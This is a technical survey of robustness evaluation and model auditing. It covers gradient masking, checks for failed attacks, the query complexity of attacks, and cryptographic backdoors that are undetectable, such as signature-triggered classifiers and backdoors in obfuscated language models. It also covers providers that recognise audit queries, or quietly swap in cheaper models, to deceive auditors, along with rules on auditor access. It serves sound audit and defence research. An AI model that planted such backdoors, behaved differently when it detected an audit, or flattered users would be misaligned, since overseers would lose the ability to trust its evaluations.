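Recent papers sometimes conclude too readily that a model has no gradient masking because a black-box attack did not beat a white-box one. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on classifiers that aren't deep networks. PGD was stronger on every type except the Laplace random-feature classifier, and the paper concludes that the other types have no gradient masking. But most of its SPSA runs used only 16 samples per gradient estimate. On an image with 784 values, the estimate would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the true gradient, so SPSA could be weaker than PGD even if masking had weakened PGD.

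*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is more careful. Its randomised CIFAR-10 model kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack and, as expected, less (76.63%) under AutoAttack's version for randomised models. A transfer attack then found more errors than AutoAttack, so the paper doesn't treat the AutoAttack figure as the worst case. Because query attacks are weak against randomised models, Square Attack's poor result is little evidence about masking.

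Some signs of gradient masking are visible in white-box results alone. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that read marks on ballots, with a budget of 255/255, which lets an attack replace the whole image. One iterative gradient attack still left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy, when it should have left none. On another version of the data, only a single-step attack reduced accuracy to zero, although a multi-step attack should be at least as strong.

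### Checking the attack itself

*Indicators of Attack Failure* proposes six automatic ways to check a gradient attack for faults without running a black-box attack. The last column of the table below gives the closest equivalent for a tester who can only query the model.

| Fault | How the check detects it | Usual repair | With queries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA, or a loss based on logits | Not possible |
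| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average over 100 tiny random perturbations | EoT | The same test, if the model returns scores |
| Discarded success | An earlier image fooled the model but the final one doesn't | Keep the best image | Save the best image in the wrapper |
| Unfinished search | The best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | More steps or a different step size | Plot the best margin or distance against queries |
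| Failed transfer | The image fools the substitute but not the target | Attack the whole defended model | The same test |
| Stuck search | An attack with no perturbation limit fails | A different loss | The same test |

The random perturbations in the second check have an L2 length of only 0.001. On average, they change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by less than a hundredth of a pixel level. The tester would have to use larger perturbations on a service that rounds pixels.

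The third check exposed a common programming error. When the paper appeared in 2022, the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks returned the last image from the search, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* then re-examines seven published defences. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence, so one percentage point is a single image. "Best APGD" is the lower robust accuracy from two untargeted versions of APGD, neither of them modified to suit the defence.

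| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Original | Best APGD | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated last layer | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-WTA | Noisy gradients, discarded successes | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients, discarded successes | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector built on adversarial weaknesses | Very small gradients, too few steps | 77% | 3% | 1% |
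| JPEG compression | Attack on a model without the compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Neural rejection | Search stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 3% |

For k-WTA, the repaired attack averages over 2,000 random points at each step. Its result of 9% is close to the 8.0% that Square Attack reached with up to 100,000 queries, although the two attacks were tested on different images. A repaired gradient attack on such a model can therefore lose much of its computational advantage over a black-box attack.

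Two evaluations that were already sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered none of the checks. Six other robust models each triggered the last check on two to ten of the ten images tested. The paper calls their evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far outside the budget may still work well inside it, and the paper doesn't show lower robust accuracies for these models. On one of the six, the model trained with extra unlabelled images, AutoAttack's three gradient attacks agreed to within about two points.

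### A procedure for testers with both kinds of access

1. **Check the gradient on ten images.** If it is zero, unavailable or very unstable, fix this with BPDA, a loss based on logits, or EoT before attacking the full set.
2. **Run gradient attacks with at least two losses.** Include a targeted attack, start from several random points and keep the best image from each run. Double the number of steps, and continue if robust accuracy falls. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks at 8/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps.
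3. **Remove the perturbation limit on a few images.** The attack should now succeed on all of them.
4. **Run black-box attacks on the images that survived.** Use Square Attack, a label-only attack and a transfer attack. If 500 of 1,000 images survive, Square Attack with 5,000 queries each takes up to 2.5 million forward passes.
5. **Investigate any successes.** On ordinary adversarially trained models, query attacks broke only about 0.2% of images that good gradient attacks had missed. If they break more than about 1%, repair the gradient attack and return to step 2.
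6. **Keep the worst result for each image.** Report the combined robust accuracy, the result of each attack and the settings.

For a randomised model, Carlini and colleagues also suggest holding the random choices fixed and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the problem is probably the attack rather than the randomness.

### What to report from queries alone

A tester who can only query the target can't carry out steps 1 and 2 on it, and so can't use the diagnostic rule. The tester's report should therefore state the access and effort behind its robust accuracy figure. For the standard adversarially trained model in the first table, it might read: "Robust accuracy is at most 53.1% at 8/255 in L∞, after one run of Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries per image and access to scores. No gradient attack was possible."

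The report should also include the results of any label-only and transfer attacks, the number of images on which an attack never started, and whether the outputs were random or rounded. If a plot of robust accuracy against queries is still falling at the end, the attack was still finding errors when it stopped, and the tester should run it for longer. On k-WTA, going from one run of 5,000 queries to ten runs of 10,000 cut the measured robust accuracy from 20.44% to 8.0%, though the 8.0% comes from a smaller sample.

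Across Croce and Hein's 28 CIFAR-10 models, the gap between Square Attack and the full ensemble ranged from 2 to 71 points. The tester cannot know where in that range a new model falls, so subtracting 7 to 10 points from a black-box result is not a reliable way to estimate the white-box one.

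## What queries cannot establish, and the access auditors need

More queries can narrow part of the gap between a black-box result and the true robust accuracy, as they did for k-WTA. Other failures stay hidden however many queries the tester makes, either because someone built the model to hide them or because the provider gives the tester different answers than it gives other users.

### How many queries an attack needs

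In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale. An attacker with unlimited queries would know the model's whole decision function, so Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries an attacker needs to do about as well as one with white-box access. Their attacker asks yes-or-no questions about predicted labels, then loses access to the model and must commit to a rule for altering every input. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could cause.

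The general bound comes from counting. After $q$ yes-or-no answers, the attacker can have arrived at no more than $2^q$ different rules. Suppose no single rule succeeds against more than a share $p$ of the classifiers that training could have produced, and the attacker may fail with probability at most $\kappa$. The rules together must cover a share of at least $1-\kappa$, so

$$q \ \ge\ \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

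If $p$ is one in a million and $\kappa$ is 10%, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

In one example, the two classes lie on parallel line segments and the training set has $2m$ points. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns each input the label of the closest training point, so each stretch of its boundary depends on only a few nearby points, and an attacker who finds one stretch learns almost nothing about the rest. The attacker needs a number of queries proportional to $m$ to reach a certain fixed share of the white-box error. If the boundary were a straight line, two binary searches would locate two points on it, enough to determine it whatever the size of the training set.

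The attacker in these proofs has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution and the training method, but not the training points. So a real tester facing the same task would need at least as many queries. The tasks are artificial, though, and the query count is for a rule that covers all inputs, so it isn't comparable with the per-image counts given earlier.

### Backdoors that no feasible number of queries can find

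Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. A dishonest contractor could add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the decision when an application contains a secret pattern, and then sell customers a small edit to their applications that guarantees approval. The bank would want to test for a backdoor before using the model.

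The construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The secret key turns a message into a string of bits called a signature, and the public key checks whether a signature matches a message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

The contractor divides the bits of an input into a message $w$, a single bit $y$ and a space $\sigma$ for a signature. The original classifier $h$ returns a number between −1 (reject) and 1 (approve). The backdoored version is

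$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To get a loan approved, the contractor sets $y$ to 0, signs $w$ and $y$ with the secret key, and writes the signature into $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ consists of unimportant bits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, the application hardly changes.

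The same trick fits easily within the usual perturbation budgets. If a two-class model takes 32 × 32 colour images and the signature has 512 bits, a common length, the signature and $y$ can occupy the lowest bits of 513 of an image's 3,072 colour values. Each value changes by at most one level, so the perturbation is at most 1/255 in L∞ and about 0.09 in L2. Every image therefore has an adversarial version within a budget of 8/255, so the true robust accuracy at that budget is zero, yet a tester might measure 60%.

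An attack can't detect these versions because the two models give identical answers until someone submits a valid signature. A signature with 511 of its 512 bits correct is as invalid as a random one, so the scores don't change as the attack gets closer, and Square Attack finds no improvement to keep and HopSkipJump no boundary to follow. Finding a trigger amounts to forging a signature, and for a scheme with the usual 128-bit security, the best known forgery takes about $2^{128}$ steps, or some $10^{22}$ years at a billion steps per second.

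The theorem covers every training method and assumes only that secure signature schemes exist. It is limited to testers with realistic computing power, because a tester with unlimited power could try every possible signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide this backdoor's signature check inside the network, and they say that someone with white-box access may be able to detect the backdoor. Even that person could not feasibly produce an input that triggers it, so an auditor could reject the model without having an adversarial example to show.

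The same paper also constructs a backdoor for random Fourier features, a training method that draws the first layer of a network at random and trains only the last. The contractor runs the method honestly on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean network, even with all the weights and training data. This backdoor is easier to steal because the trigger is the same change for every input, so anyone who sees it once can reuse it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method that ends by deliberately scrambling the finished model.

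Neither queries nor weights can therefore rule out such backdoors when the tester distrusts whoever trained the model, though this doesn't suggest that ordinary models contain them. A client can block the second construction by supplying the random numbers used in training and verifying that the contractor used them. Adding noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can also destroy a trigger without detecting it. But the noise has to be larger than the trigger's changes, and a contractor who knows the noise level can design a trigger that withstands it.

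### A provider that recognises the audit

A dishonest provider can deceive an auditor without cryptography if it can tell which queries come from the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) recounts a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to search its Ad Library for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scams it found. The regulators' searches then looked clean, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

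They also calculate how little a provider has to change. Their audit compares how often two groups get a favourable decision and allows a certain gap between the rates. To hide an excess gap, the provider must change at least

$$m = (\text{true gap} - \text{allowed gap}) \times n_{\min}$$

answers, rounded up, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, hiding an excess of 1 percentage point takes two changed answers.

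An auditor can include canaries, which are inputs for which they already know the model's real answer, perhaps from an ordinary user account. If the provider fails to recognise a canary with probability $r$, then $k$ canaries among $n$ queries reveal the manipulation with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - r\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

For two changes in 400 answers, five canaries and $r$ = 0.8, this is only 2%.

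Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider first label a much larger set of candidates. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that returns database entries without revealing which ones, to read a random selection of the answers. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to spread its changes across the whole set. With 2,000 candidates, their formula implies that the provider must change 220 answers for a 95% chance of passing, and five canaries would have a 37% chance of exposing these changes.

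That figure is probably too optimistic. The proof shows that 220 changes are enough but doesn't rule out a smaller number. If approval rates are near 50%, a normal approximation suggests that about 80 changes would be enough, which lowers the chance of detection to about 15%, still far better than 2%. In the paper's calculations for three real datasets, hiding the selection often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But on a hate-speech dataset whose smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, the chance stayed very low even with 50 canaries.

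This protocol suits tests with fixed inputs. Square Attack and HopSkipJump can't use it, because the provider must label every candidate before the attack receives any answers. The provider would also easily recognise their near-identical queries.

Secret reference data can also help. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider an auditor who checks whether answers are plausible as well as fair. If the provider knows how the auditor judges plausibility, for instance because the auditor uses a public dataset, it can always choose answers that pass both checks. An auditor with a private labelled dataset can catch some manipulation, because the provider has to guess which false answers will look plausible.

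A language-model provider may serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the advertised model. Even without this trick, small substitutions are hard to detect from the output text. Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save money. The classifiers' accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing.

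*API-TAIL* (2026) detects a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers slightly, whereas partial substitution adds individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce. The method needs few queries and rarely flags honest providers, but it fails if the provider recognises those queries and answers them with the genuine model. Cai and colleagues suggest hardware that certifies which model produced an answer, but providers would have to adopt it, and a certified model could still contain a signature backdoor.

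### Whether an audit needs more than queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need white-box access and also "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. They warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating trust that the system has not earned. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) is a reply by Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out black-box audits. She answers their five limits in turn:

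| Limit of black-box audits, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study parts of the system, such as filters, separately | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
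| Results can mislead, because a model may pass a discrimination test and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based on queries are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| The results give little help with repairs | Repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who did them would have a conflict of interest |

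O'Neil accepts the second, fourth and fifth limits as facts but denies that they are flaws. Much of the dispute is therefore about what an audit is for. She is right if the question is whether a lender approved fewer loans for one group last year, because an auditor can answer that directly from the lender's records and gradients would add nothing.

But those records go beyond black-box access as this literature defines it. A tester who can only send queries doesn't learn who applied for loans or what happened to the applicants. O'Neil's method leaves the model closed and relies on documents from the company or a regulator, which is close to what Casper and colleagues mean by outside-the-box access. The method also depends on accurate records. Godinot and colleagues note that Meta once gave researchers data with errors that undermined published work.

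Historical records are weak evidence about the worst case. A spam filter's logs from last year record which messages got through, but not which ones a determined attacker could get through next year. The white-box attacks that Casper and colleagues recommend have a clear advantage here, given the gaps already measured between gradient attacks and Square Attack. O'Neil's third reply also fails if the provider knows the tests, because changing two answers may be enough to pass.

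Ordinary queries to a released model can't establish what it could do after someone modifies it. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a few examples can undo this. To find out whether the harmful ability remains, an auditor has to fine-tune the model.

White-box access also lets auditors examine a model's internal values. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for differences. With internal access, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal values. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt to the user's politics, though not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

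Documents can reveal problems that are hard to see in any model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse imagery that others had overlooked. Internal test results also save outside auditors time by showing what the developer has already tried.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that some contexts need more. It also says that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This guarantee holds only if the provider gives auditors and users the same system.

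### Giving auditors gradients without giving them the model

Developers object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer with three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The model stays on the developer's servers and auditors run their methods through an interface. They could first write and debug their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one.
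- **Physical.** Auditors work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities.
- **Legal.** Contracts, confidentiality rules and conflict-of-interest laws bind the auditors, as they do in finance.

For robustness tests, the technical option could be a small addition to the wrappers described earlier. The developer's server would accept an image and a label and return the gradient as well as the scores. The tester could then run a gradient attack without knowing which framework computed the gradient.

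An attack that takes 100 steps on each of 1,000 images needs 100,000 gradients. For 224 × 224 colour images, each gradient takes up 0.6 megabytes, so the total is 60 gigabytes. Many L∞ attacks use only the signs of the gradients, and sending only those would reduce the total to about 2 gigabytes and reveal less about the model. The tester can check whether a gradient is genuine by using two queries to compute a finite difference along it.

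Even with such an interface, the gradient may be useless if the system contains a step like JPEG compression, and the tester would then need access to the parts on either side of that step. Gradients can also leak the model. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the difference between two logits is exactly the difference between the two classes' weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else decides.

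Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, can run an auditor's test without exposing the model or the test (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). They still need to become more efficient for large computations, and all parties must be online at the same time.

### What the rules of 2025 and 2026 provide

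The strongest right of access belongs to a regulator. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission can request access to a model through an interface, and to source code, weights and the infrastructure that runs the model. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

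One provision that bears directly on audit manipulation lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's access. This makes it harder for the provider to study the audit afterwards, though it could still recognise some queries as they arrive. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and must consider any contracts they had with providers in the previous 12 months. The regulation gives no rights to other outside auditors. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

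Those auditors depend more on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless they can show that it is as safe as one already assessed, or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must give the evaluators adequate access, for example to gradients, activations, logits and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

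Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. They propose three levels: queries with minimal information, partial access to internal values, and full white-box access with comprehensive information. In their reading, each level matches one of the Code's own standards, so a company could satisfy the lowest standard with queries alone. Auditors also have little time. Two outside groups had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

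Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits start in 2028 and examine whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

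This is mainly access to documents, and an auditor could check a developer's compliance without querying the model. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the state has no explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. Neither the Illinois law nor the EU rules described here would help a bank that wants to inspect a loan classifier supplied by an outside contractor. The bank would have to negotiate access to the weights and the training process in its contract.
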